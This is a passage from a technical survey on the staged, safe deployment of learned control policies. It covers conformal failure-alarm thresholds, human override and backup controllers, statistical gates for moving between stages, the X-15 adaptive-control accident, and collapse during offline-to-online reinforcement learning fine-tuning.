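Developers often set alarm thresholds by **conformal prediction**, which needs only successful runs. In a simple version, they set the threshold to the highest score seen in n successful runs. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1 runs, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm is at most 1/(n + 1). The surgical study used 19 runs, which gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Römer and colleagues used ten runs for each real task, for which the same argument guarantees a rate of at most 1/11, or about 9%.

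The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The guarantee also requires **exchangeability**, meaning that the calibration runs and the new runs could have occurred in any order without changing the statistics. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that developers have no runs of unseen tasks when they calibrate the threshold. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) treats its stated error rate as approximate even under familiar conditions, because it omits a correction for the limited number of runs.

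Under distribution shift, the false-alarm rate can rise sharply. Suppose the highest score in each successful run follows a bell curve and the threshold gives 5% false alarms. If new lighting raises every score by one standard deviation, the rate rises to 26%. If a change lowers the scores instead, the monitor will miss more failures.

Römer and colleagues averaged their results over target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, but even the band threshold produced a rate of 16%. Some test runs were under altered conditions, which the guarantee does not cover. They also used the same successful runs to train the monitor and set its thresholds, which the proof does not strictly allow. Either could have contributed to the excess false alarms.

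Unfamiliar inputs can still be a useful warning. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), a robot trained only with white and grey towels usually failed when it met a different towel. But to recalibrate the warning threshold for such a change, developers need successful runs under the new conditions, which they can collect only by letting the policy operate there.

### What human supervision assumes

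In *Deploying Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a human should override an offline-trained policy whenever the human's action differs from the policy's by more than a set tolerance. The system carries out the human's action, records it and later uses the records to fine-tune the policy. In simulated runs of up to 1,000 steps, this procedure reduced disagreements from 264 to 81 for a hopping robot and from 253 to 118 for a walking robot. For a traffic-light controller, disagreements fell from 457 to 147 and the traffic score rose from 906 to 928.

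Li and colleagues also tested a way to choose among five policies trained with CQL. The method tries each policy in operation, including the poor ones, then favours those with high scores or few trials so far. The score combines reward and agreement with the expert. Within about 100 runs, the method came close to the best available policy. On a simulated running robot, the policy chosen by trial disagreed with the expert 72 times per run, compared with 554 for the policy with the highest estimated value.

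The "human" in these experiments was another trained policy, and in the robot tasks its own training records supplied the offline data. It assessed every step, responded immediately and was always available, which a real supervisor could not do. If the hopping robot made ten decisions a second, even 81 disagreements in 1,000 steps would mean an override about every 1.2 seconds. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the expert and the environment stay the same. Their score also penalises every large disagreement, even when the policy's action is better than the expert's.

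Real operators have to anticipate failure. *Res-HIL* (2026) trains robots on delicate handling tasks and has the operator take over when a movement is likely to cause failure or damage, then return control once the robot can recover. This is the Simplex rule with human judgement in place of a calculation. In the vehicle example, a person who needs 1.5 s to notice the danger and brake must start at 25 m, so an automatic backup still has to guard the last 12 m.

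*UniIntervene++* (2026) has a learned agent decide when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, and keeps human takeover as a backup. This could reduce the operator's workload, but it adds another learned component that developers have to test.

Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident where a human could not act in time. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him to recover. The automatic ground-collision system then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

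People also have to leave such a system switched on. During its development, one pilot said pilots would probably turn it off after a single unnecessary pull-up. Engineers therefore measured when pilots would begin a recovery themselves. They judged that an automatic pull-up would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left to avoid the ground.

### The three modes of NASA's E1

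NASA's Learn-to-Fly project tested flight controllers that learn a model of the aircraft while flying it. According to *Learn to Fly Test Setup and Concept of Operations*, the project used a modified off-the-shelf powered aircraft and four gliders at Fort A. P. Hill in Virginia. Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2021), in *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models*, report flights of an unmanned aircraft called E1, which had three modes:

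- In **safety mode**, a pilot on the ground controlled the aircraft directly. The pilot used this mode for take-off and landing and could return to it at any time.
- In **pilot command pass-through mode**, the pilot still flew, but the computer added small test movements to the commands. The aircraft's response provided data for the model.
- In **full autonomy mode**, the computer handled guidance, modelling and control, and the pilot's commands had no effect.

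In the first flights, the pilot collected data in pass-through mode before giving the autopilot control. The team repeated the handover at different headings, bank angles and speeds, and reported no significant disturbance when control changed. They tested the autopilot near a stall only after it had performed well in these conditions.

In later flights, a hidden feedback loop moved some of the control surfaces to make the aircraft less stable, and the autopilot had to control the aircraft while learning its new behaviour. In the most unstable pitch test, the aircraft oscillated at first but settled within a few seconds. The pilot could barely control the same configuration, even with almost full movement of the stick.

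The pilot was still an effective backup because the instability was artificial. The team could switch off the feedback loop that caused it and give the pilot a stable aircraft to land. If physical damage had caused the same instability, switching modes would not have removed it, and the pilot would have had to land a barely controllable aircraft.

The mathematical guarantee did not fully cover the flights either. The stability condition that Snyder and colleagues could verify required at least 2.15 seconds between changes to the model, but the aircraft updated its model every 0.2 seconds. They note that the condition may be stricter than necessary and that the model settled soon after learning began. The successful flights are evidence for that controller under the tested conditions, but weaker evidence for policies trained offline, because the flights used a model-based adaptive controller.

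### When the backup's assumptions are wrong

The 12 m switching distance assumes that the vehicle can brake at 5 m/s². If rain reduces this to 3 m/s² and the backup takes over at 12 m, the vehicle travels 2 m before the brakes act and reaches the obstacle at √(10² − 2 × 3 × 10), or about 6.3 m/s. The decision module applied its rule correctly, but the rule is wrong for a wet road. The safety filter has the same problem, because h also assumes braking at 5 m/s². Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees based on a model are invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model.

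A failed sensor can mislead the policy and the backup at the same time. In an F-16 with a faulty navigation unit, the ground-collision avoidance system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Its designers included checks on the incoming data to prevent this. The backup must also leave the system in a state that is safe in the circumstances. Stopping is often a sensible fallback for a test vehicle, but a stopped car can create a hazard in traffic, as a later section describes.

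Developers can widen the margins. If they plan for braking at 3 m/s², the backup must take control 18.7 m from the obstacle. On a dry road, this is 6.7 m earlier than necessary, and the backup will sometimes intervene when the policy would have stopped safely on its own. Developers could instead keep the 12 m switching distance and limit the vehicle to about 7.9 m/s, which is 21% slower. The F-16 system gives pilots a similar choice. Its normal mode has larger buffers, and a second mode reduces them for low flying but provides less protection.

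A robust model replaces the single braking figure with a range, such as 3 to 5 m/s², and requires the backup to work for every value in it. In this example, the answer is again 18.7 m. The approach is more useful when several quantities are uncertain, because the computer can calculate which combinations are possible instead of adding a separate worst-case margin for each. It requires more computation, and a wide range still leaves the policy less room to operate.

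Neither remedy helps outside the range the developers considered. On ice that allows braking at only 1 m/s², the vehicle needs 52 m to stop. A limit designed for 3 m/s² therefore also requires an operating domain that excludes icy roads and a way to detect ice before the vehicle needs to brake hard.

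## How much evidence is enough to move to the next stage?

The limits in the previous section reduce the risk of a first live trial, but developers eventually have to decide whether to relax them. If they choose the pass mark after seeing the results, they can find one that almost any policy meets. A gate should therefore state five things in advance:

- the **measure**, including exactly what counts as a failure
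- the **threshold** the policy must meet
- the **amount of operation** the trial must include
- the **conditions** that operation must cover
- the **events that send the policy back** a stage, and how it can return.

Even deciding what to measure can be hard. A car's safety monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly, and some logs record that it failed but not how. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. Needless interventions are also hard to count, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

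### A three-phase proposal for industrial plants

Industrial control networks often keep the same addresses for years, which gives attackers time to map them. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned policy that keeps changing the addresses. A badly timed change can delay a command to a pump or valve, so a learned model of the plant first predicts the physical effect. A filter blocks the change if the prediction is too close to the edge of the safe range. For a new plant, the paper proposes three phases.

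| Phase | What the policy may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode, 14 days | Observe only, while the plant model learns from live sensors | Error below 0.1 for seven consecutive days |
| Conservative mode, 14 days | Change addresses at most every 240 seconds, with double the normal safety margin | No violations in 5,000 changes |
| Full operation | Change addresses at most every 120 seconds, with the normal margin | None |

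The three phases are a proposal. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues did not test them, and they tested the policy only in a software emulation of a water-treatment plant.

The proposal defines a violation as a tank level or acidity reading that stays outside its range for two consecutive one-second samples. During the second phase, any violation restores the fixed addresses and alerts an operator. The rule for leaving shadow mode is less clear, because "error" could mean the model's prediction error or the plant's deviation from its setpoints.

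The required amount of operation is also ambiguous. At the policy's maximum rate of one change every 240 seconds, 5,000 changes take 13.9 days, so it would have to work at that rate for almost the whole 14-day phase. In the emulation it made 22.5 changes an hour, and at half that rate 5,000 changes would take 18.5 days. The gate should specify whether the phase ends after 14 days or after 5,000 changes.

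Two weeks may also miss the conditions that matter. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues recorded no violations in 50 emulated runs when the model matched the plant. When they altered the model to represent a mismatch caused by wear, they recorded one violation in 50 runs with a 10% loss of pump efficiency and five with combined pump and valve wear. The plant's tracking error in the pump test was 0.089, so the policy would still have left shadow mode if that is the error the gate refers to.

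### What zero failures show

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

For 5,000 changes, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 6 in 10,000. At 22.5 changes an hour, that rate would cause a violation about every three days, and a second phase without violations could not rule it out. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 changes without a violation, or 2.3 years at one change every 240 seconds.

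The 95% describes how the test performs, not the probability that this policy is safe. A policy with a violation rate of 6 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 2 in 10,000 has a 37% chance. The test also rejects good policies, including 39% of those with a rate of 1 in 10,000.

These figures depend on the trials being independent. All 5,000 changes would happen in the same fortnight, with the same equipment and similar weather. If violations depend mainly on conditions that vary from day to day, the evidence is closer to 14 trials than to 5,000. Fourteen days without a violation give an upper bound of 19% for the chance of a violation on any one day.

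*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives a driving example in which the assessor doubts that successive miles are independent. It finds, surprisingly, that a record with some failures can eventually bring confidence close to certainty. This is probably because scattered failures show whether failures cluster, which a perfect record cannot show.

### Extra attempts and repeated looks

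A zero-failure gate remains valid if developers check it every day, because one violation at any point fails the trial. It becomes weaker if they restart the count after a violation. Suppose a policy's true violation rate is 6 in 10,000, and the developers make a change that doesn't help before each new attempt. Each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 40%.

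Extending a trial causes a similar problem. Suppose developers accept a policy if the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is no higher than 6 in 10,000. That takes 5,000 changes with no violations, about 7,900 with one or about 10,500 with two. If developers fix any one of these trial lengths in advance, a policy whose true violation rate is 6 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing. But if they plan for 5,000 changes and extend the trial after a violation, that chance rises to 7.6% if they allow one extension and 9.4% if they allow two.

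The same thing happens when developers compare two controllers and stop as soon as the difference looks significant. If the controllers are equally good and developers test at the 5% level at each of five evenly spaced looks, they will find a false difference about 14% of the time. One remedy is to use a stricter level of about 1.6% at each look, which keeps the overall chance of a false difference at 5%.

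A **sequential test** lets developers check the evidence after every trial. For the water plant, they could choose an unacceptable violation rate of 6 in 10,000 changes and a good rate of 1 in 10,000, then calculate how many times more probable the record is under the good rate than under the unacceptable one. This ratio starts at 1. Each change without a violation multiplies it by 0.9999/0.9994, or about 1.0005, and each violation divides it by 6. The policy passes if the ratio reaches 20 and goes back a stage if it falls to 1/20.

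If the policy has the unacceptable rate, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, which on average neither grows nor shrinks. A gambler who starts with 1 and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The chance of a false pass is therefore at most 5%, however often the developers check the results. By the same reasoning, a policy with the good rate has at least a 95% chance of passing, compared with 61% under the zero-failure rule.

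With this extra flexibility, a policy with no violations needs about 6,000 changes to pass instead of 5,000, and each violation adds about 3,600. Two violations in the first 1,000 changes send the policy back. Because the test allows isolated violations, it suits minor excursions better than events that could injure someone. For those events, developers can keep the rule that any violation stops the trial at once.

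### How many trials a comparison needs

Robot experiments are often too small to show which policy is better. When Yang and colleagues tested a stiffness adjustment on a real robot, success rose from 50% to 73%, or from 20 to 29 successes in 40 trials each. If the adjustment made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of this size at the 5% significance level, the team would need about 70 trials per version. Distinguishing success rates of 85% and 90% would take nearly 700 trials per version.

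Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues report a similar difficulty. In 50 emulated runs each, their policy caused no violations and the most similar earlier method caused five. A difference at least this large would occur by chance 5.6% of the time if the two methods were equally safe. They point out that, because the earlier method caused only five violations, even a perfect record could not have reached the 5% significance level. Developers can make this calculation before a trial and avoid running one that cannot produce a clear result.

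### Using safe operation to justify more operation

Zero-failure bounds require an enormous amount of evidence when failures must be very rare. Aircraft regulators face the same problem, because flight tests cover perhaps a thousand flights, while a successful aircraft type will make tens of millions of flights. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests first claiming only that the few aircraft in service will be safe for the next six months. If they are, that experience supports a claim about a larger fleet for the following six months.

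Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turned this idea into a method for deciding how quickly to expand a fleet. An assessor first estimates the probability that the system's design will never cause a mishap. If the design does have a fault, the rate at which it causes mishaps is unknown, so the method, a form of **conservative Bayesian inference**, assumes the rate that makes the safe record most misleading. This rate is low enough for the fault to have caused no mishaps so far but high enough for it to cause one soon.

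Let x be the chance that a faulty system gets through the past operation without a mishap, and let future operation be k times as long. The confidence in a mishap-free future is then the smallest value, over all x between 0 and 1, of

[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x].

Suppose P, the probability before the trial that the design has no fault, is 82%. The system has run safely for 1,000 hours, and the developers want to run it for another 1,000. The worst value of x, the chance that a fault stays hidden for 1,000 hours, is 47.5%. Before the trial, the chance of a safe first 1,000 hours was therefore 82% + 18% × 47.5%, or about 91%. After those safe hours, the probability that the design has no fault rises from 82% to about 91%. The other 9% is the chance that it has a fault, which would again have a 47.5% chance of staying hidden, so the probability that the next 1,000 hours will be safe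 is 91% + 9% × 47.5%, or 95%.

The table shows the initial confidence P that different plans require.

| Future operation as a multiple of past operation | For 90% confidence in no mishaps | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A record of safe operation adds a lot to an assessor's modest initial confidence that the controller will operate safely for a short period. If the period is 100 times longer than the record, almost all the confidence has to come from what the assessor believed beforehand.

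A growing fleet uses up its permitted operating time faster. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, five industrial vehicles run safely for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months. With an initial confidence of 92%, this record supports another 600 vehicle-months at 95% confidence. Those 600 vehicle-months would last the same five vehicles ten years, but only about ten months if the operator adds ten vehicles a month. If the operator adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, they last 15.4 months.

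### Where the initial confidence comes from

The method cannot create the initial confidence, and small doubts have large effects. Strigini (2025) gives an example in workshop slides. A safety analysis claims a mishap probability of 1 in 10 million per mission, but the assessor is only 90% sure that the analysis is right. If it is wrong, the probability could be 1 in 100. The combined figure is

90% × 10⁻⁷ + 10% × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

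which is 10,000 times the claimed value and comes almost entirely from the doubt. Safe operation under close monitoring then gradually reduces the doubt.

It is also hard to believe that a learned policy will never cause a mishap. Bishop and colleagues accept this for driverless cars on public roads, but treat a very low accident rate as zero in the early trials. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the rate is no more than 1 accident per 100 million kilometres. Over 100 vehicle-months at 10,000 kilometres a month, even that rate gives only a 1% chance of an accident, which is small enough to ignore when the accepted risk is 10%. The approximation allows future operation three times as long as the safe record, but it becomes invalid as the distance grows.

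### When the conditions change

Bishop and colleagues also assume that the vehicles keep running in the same places, at the same times and on the same kinds of trip. Staged deployment changes some of these conditions at almost every gate. In the water-plant proposal, the last phase halves the safety margin and doubles the maximum rate of address changes. The 5,000 clean changes are evidence about the old margin, so the argument supports extending the second phase more directly than starting the third.

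*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence can carry over to a new context. In its numerical example, a driverless car completes up to 1,000 scenarios without a failure in autumn and winter, then operates in spring and summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the second period is no more dangerous than the first, and 80% confident that the failure rate in each period is at most 1 in 10,000. The aim is to show that the failure rate in the second period is below 1 in 1,000.

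With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the worst-case confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows, because more winter driving cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

That doubt is a matter of judgement. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base the 90% on a fall in adverse scenarios from 14% to 9%, but a policy that copes with rain and fails in low summer sun could still do worse. Their example also moves from harder conditions to easier ones, whereas staged deployment usually starts in good weather and light traffic and then expands to other conditions. An assessor would therefore rarely have grounds to call the next stage "no worse".

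### How much evidence survives an update

An update can change a policy's behaviour even in familiar conditions. *Certified Control* (2021) takes the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier driving. It cites an estimate that showing a lower fatality rate than human drivers takes 275 million miles, and on the strict view each update would restart that count. A policy that retrains every night and acts every five minutes makes only 288 decisions before it is replaced. Even 288 decisions without a failure would establish only that the failure rate is below about 1% per decision.

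Following the strict view can mean discarding useful evidence, for example when an update only corrects a spelling mistake in a log message. Salako and Muhammad cite work that applies earlier evidence to an updated version if the assessor has reason to believe it is an improvement. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume the software does not change and leave updates to future work.

If the policy always gives the same command for the same inputs, developers can check which runs in the old record still count as evidence for the new version. They run the new version on the recorded inputs and compare its commands with those of the old version. If every command in a run matches, the new version would have produced the same run, so it still counts. If the commands first differ at step 40, developers cannot tell from the record what the new version would have caused after that point. The matching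 runs therefore cover the situations the update did not affect, and developers need new trials for the rest. Few runs would match exactly, because most retrained networks change their continuous outputs at least slightly at every step.

### Dividing a small budget of live operation

Before the final gate, developers may have many candidate policies and little time on the real system. They can use that time to test the candidates or fine-tune one. In simulations of walking and running robots, Bozkurt and colleagues compared ways of using 160,000 steps on 16 candidates. On their scale, 100 is the best result any candidate could have reached, judged in hindsight.

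| Use of the budget | Average score |
|---|---|
| Choose by off-policy estimate and use no live steps | 31.0 |
| Fine-tune only the policy with the best off-policy estimate | 36.7 |
| Test all 16 equally, without fine-tuning | 78.5 |
| Switch between candidates as results come in | 85.0 |

In each round, the switching method fine-tunes one candidate policy for 10,000 steps and tests it for another 10,000. It then forecasts how well that policy might eventually perform, and the candidate with the most optimistic forecast goes into the next round. Most of the improvement over off-policy selection came from testing the candidates, and fine-tuning added a little more.

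The balance was different in a follow-up by Bozkurt and colleagues, which used more kinds of task and a budget of one million steps. The best candidate scored only 28.6 without fine-tuning, so testing alone could not find a good policy. Fine-tuning one randomly chosen candidate gave 64.3, dividing the steps equally gave 63.1, and switching gave 82.3. Switching did less well in simulated swimming and four-legged walking, where policies could go a long time without improving and the method could use up the budget searching for one that did.

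These budgets are small for a simulator, but on a plant that takes one step every five minutes, 160,000 steps take about 18 months. As with off-policy bounds, picking the highest of 16 test scores favours a candidate that scored well by chance, so the chosen policy needs fresh trials at the gate, and the budget has to include them. Showing with 95% confidence that the policy's failure rate is below 5% takes 59 more trials without a failure.

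## What goes wrong when the policy keeps learning in operation?

When a policy learns while it controls the system, each update takes effect before developers can test it and changes the data from which the policy learns next. A mistake can then produce data that reinforce it. Engineers encountered this problem in aircraft long before neural networks were used for control.

### The X-15 and its self-adjusting controller

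The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had a controller called the MH-96 that adjusted its own gains. A **gain** is the number by which a controller multiplies an error to get a correction. A high gain gives a quick response, but too high a gain makes the aircraft oscillate.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, describe how the MH-96 found the highest gain that was still stable. It filtered its own control signal to pick out the frequencies at which instability would first appear, then calculated

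y = |filtered control signal| − threshold.

The system lowered the gain when y was positive and raised it otherwise. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest. But the design always kept the gain close to the edge of instability, and the system was known to oscillate near its maximum gain.

On 15 November 1967, a minute after launch, an electric motor in a wing-tip experiment began to arc. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct what followed in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on, the pitch and roll dampers disengaged, and the aircraft slowly turned away from its flight path and entered a spin. After three turns it came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later,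 the MH-96 entered a **limit cycle**, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26° per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and the pilot, Major Michael Adams, died.

There is good evidence that the adaptive controller contributed to the break-up. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction to structural loads from the oscillating control surfaces. They also found that Adams had probably forgotten to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. But they trace the start of the accident to the arcing equipment, which nobody had tested for flight conditions. They conclude that the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*,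 Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) likewise blame a combination of electrical, flight-control and instrument failures that affected the pilot's decisions.

Whether the adaptive controller also caused the earlier loss of control is disputed. Dydek and colleagues rebuilt the MH-96 from published descriptions and simulated the flight, representing the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, spun and developed a limit cycle, much like the real one. It recovered when they simulated it with a modern adaptive controller instead. They conclude that the X-15 would have completed every flight safely with such a controller.

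The simulation shows that a fault of this kind could defeat the MH-96, but not that it did so in 1967. The 80% loss was an assumption, and the simulation had no pilot who could misread a display. It also failed to reproduce two of the reported events, the excessive rocking of the wings and the recovery from the spin.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace until then to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Engineers kept working on the idea, and NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive controller for the Space Launch System rocket that borrows from the X-15 design.

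### Rohrs's example of a gain that keeps rising

By about 1980, theorists had proved that certain adaptive controllers remain stable while they learn, provided the designer knows the general form of the plant's response. Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT then showed that the guarantee could fail if the model left out a small part of that response. Engineers call the omitted parts **unmodelled dynamics**.

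In Rohrs's example, the designer treats the plant as a single slow lag of one second. The real plant also has two much faster lags, of about a fifteenth of a second, which an engineer might reasonably ignore. If the slow lag were the whole plant, any positive feedback gain k that opposes the error would be safe. With the fast lags included, the behaviour depends on the equation

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0,

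and the plant is stable only if 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458k, so k must stay below about 17.

The learning rule raises k at a rate proportional to e × y, where y is the measured output and e is the difference between y and the desired output. A small, steady vibration in the measurement appears in both e and y, so their product contains its square, which is never negative. No gain can remove the vibration, so the rule keeps raising k. At the worst frequency, about 2.6 cycles per second, feedback multiplies the vibration by 1/(1 − k/17). When k reaches 8.5, the vibration has doubled and k rises about four times as fast. The controller can therefore follow its target well for a long time and then diverge within seconds.

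The example is mathematically sound, but its practical importance is in doubt. The control theorist Karl Åström argued in 1983 that the failures depended on test signals that carried too little information about the plant at the frequencies where the model was accurate. Later designs stop the drift by ignoring small errors or limiting the gain. The example consists of a calculation and simulations, so it shows that this kind of failure is possible but not how often it happens in real machines.

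### How cautious values pull down a good policy

A similar feedback loop can ruin a policy at the start of offline-to-online fine-tuning. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers discard the offline data as online learning begins. One of their tests, kitchen-partial, has a simulated robot arm complete four kitchen tasks in sequence. Policies trained with CQL and IQL, the two cautious offline methods described earlier, fell to nearly 0% success as soon as fine-tuning began and never recovered. CalQL, a version of CQL that keeps its value estimates on a more realistic scale, dropped and recovered but struggled to improve on its starting level. All three methods worked as intended when the offline data stayed in the training mix.

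Zhou and colleagues use **unlearning** for an initial drop in performance, which may be temporary, and **forgetting** for damage so severe that further training can hardly repair it. They observed unlearning with CalQL and forgetting with CQL and IQL.

The cooling plant can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose the policy supplies water at 44 °F, which uses 9.6 kWh per step and has a true value of −480. The alternative, 42 °F, has a value of −500. In operation, the plant reaches a humid afternoon that the log barely covers. Offline training has pushed the estimates for unfamiliar actions there down to −700, although the true value is still −480. The next target for 44 °F is then

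−9.6 + 0.98 × (−700) ≈ −696.

The energy reading was correct, but the estimate for 44 °F has fallen far below the one for 42 °F, so the policy switches to 42 °F, the worse setting. If 42 °F also leads to a humid afternoon, its estimate falls to −696 too, and the policy switches again.

New readings correct the error slowly. While the plant stays in the humid conditions, each full update removes only 2% of the remaining error, so halving it takes about 34 updates. Meanwhile, training that still penalises untested actions pushes the estimates down further, which Zhou and colleagues call a downward spiral. By the time the estimates recover, the policy may have lost the behaviour that made it perform well.

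This explanation fits CQL better than IQL, because CQL, unlike IQL, is designed to lower the values of untested actions. IQL's estimates also fell at the start of fine-tuning, so this design cannot be the whole cause.

### Testing the diagnosis with a warm-up

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned CalQL with 0%, 5%, 10% or 25% offline data in each training batch to see what that data contributed. With smaller shares, the policy performed worse and the value function's estimates diverged further on the offline data. The value function's errors on newly collected data stayed small at every share, so a developer who monitored only the training error on live data would have missed the problem.

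If the sudden change in data causes the trouble, a more gradual change should reduce it. Zhou and colleagues' method, Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning (**WSRL**), runs the pretrained policy unchanged for 5,000 steps and stores the resulting data. Learning then starts from this data, using an ordinary online algorithm that does not penalise untested actions. The first updates use situations that the pretrained policy reaches, where its value estimates are less pessimistic, so the learning targets are more accurate.

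WSRL outperformed the other methods that discarded the offline data across seven simulated tasks, except that one matched it on the robot-hand tasks. Removing the warm-up made WSRL's results worse or much more variable in three environments. Filling the store with random actions instead gave little benefit, so the benefit depended on which policy had produced the data. A warm-up of 1,000 steps was sometimes too short, and 20,000 steps slowed later improvement in a kitchen task.

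These results support the diagnosis, but WSRL's performance still dipped when learning began, before recovering faster than CQL or CalQL. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues kept the policy fixed for the first 10,000 or 30,000 steps and trained only the value function. Performance still dipped once the policy started to change, which suggests that poor initial values were not the only problem. They argue that without the offline data, no method can avoid an initial drop in every task, because in some tasks a tiny change in an action removes the entire reward.

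They also tried WSRL on a real robot arm that inserts a block with pegs into matching holes. Success rose from 13 out of 20 attempts to 20 out of 20 after 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning. This is encouraging, but it is a single laboratory task in which a failed attempt does little harm. In a cooling plant with five-minute steps, the warm-up alone would take 17 days, and a 10,000-step dip in performance would last five weeks.

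Plant operators can usually avoid the most severe version of the collapse by keeping their old data, since a year of five-minute records takes up little storage. Luo and colleagues' cooling controller, for example, retrained every day on all its data. Other developers may have to discard theirs because of privacy rules, licences or limited memory in the machine. Even operators who can keep everything may have reason to drop some old records, which can become misleading when equipment wears.

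### When a policy imitates its own narrow experience

*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, October 2026) reported a second cause of collapse, in the policy instead of the value function. The controllers in the study combine a **behavioural prior**, a network that learns from the offline data which actions are plausible in each situation, with a value function that guides the choice among those actions. In the simplest version, the prior proposes 32 or 64 candidate actions and the controller carries out the one with the highest estimated value.

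During offline training, the prior learns by imitating the recorded actions. Many methods continue this imitation during fine-tuning to keep the policy close to known behaviour. But if the developers have discarded the offline data, the only actions left to imitate are the controller's own recent ones.

Suppose the prior proposes 46 °F water one time in ten, and the value function at first wrongly ranks that setting last. With 32 candidates, the controller would choose 46 °F only if all 32 proposals were 46 °F, which will never happen in practice. The new data therefore contain no examples of it, and a prior that imitates those data stops proposing it. The controller then cannot choose 46 °F even if the value function later corrects its ranking. A frozen prior would still include 46 °F among the 32 candidates 97% of the time, so the controller could use the correction immediately.

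Islam and colleagues compared a prior that kept learning by imitation with a frozen one on five tasks in each of seven simulated domains, with three training runs per task. The tasks included arranging cubes, solving a button puzzle, dribbling a ball and walking through mazes. Each controller trained on offline data for a million updates, lost access to those data and then learned online for a million steps. Freezing the prior while the value function kept learning improved the overall results of all three methods tested, and often brought them close to the results they achieved when they kept the offline data.

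They also varied how long imitation continued. The table gives the final success rates in two of the domains.

| Online steps before imitation stopped | Arranging two cubes | Dribbling a ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 71% |
| 200,000 | 71% | 49% |
| 500,000 | 53% | 50% |
| 800,000 | 61% | 51% |
| Never stopped | 40% | 19% |

Stopping late recovered part of the loss. In another test in the same study, one of the methods ended at 0% in both domains when imitation continued. The bottom row is hard to compare with that test, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

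Several further measurements support the proposed cause. When imitation continued, the prior's error on withheld offline actions rose sharply within the first 100,000 steps. Its proposals became less varied, the controller visited fewer kinds of state, and the value function became worse at separating good runs from bad ones. Making the imitation term ten times weaker or ten times stronger did not prevent the collapse, and neither did clearing the optimiser's stored statistics, which might have been out of date after the change in data. A warm-up of 25,000 steps prevented complete failure, but a frozen prior still gave better results after the same warm-up.

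Freezing the prior worked only when it could represent several distinct actions for the same situation. When Islam and colleagues replaced the prior with a simpler network that spreads its proposals around a single preferred action, performance collapsed even without further imitation. A frozen prior also cannot learn a new kind of action if the plant changes. All the experiments, including those that used human demonstrations, were simulations in which the plant stayed the same, so they did not test how a frozen prior performs after a change such as a fouled chiller.

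### Damage from exploration

Benchmarks mostly score a policy by its success after a set number of steps. A real robot can be damaged by a fall and its reward can be wrong, whereas a simulated robot restarts undamaged and its reward is correct by construction.

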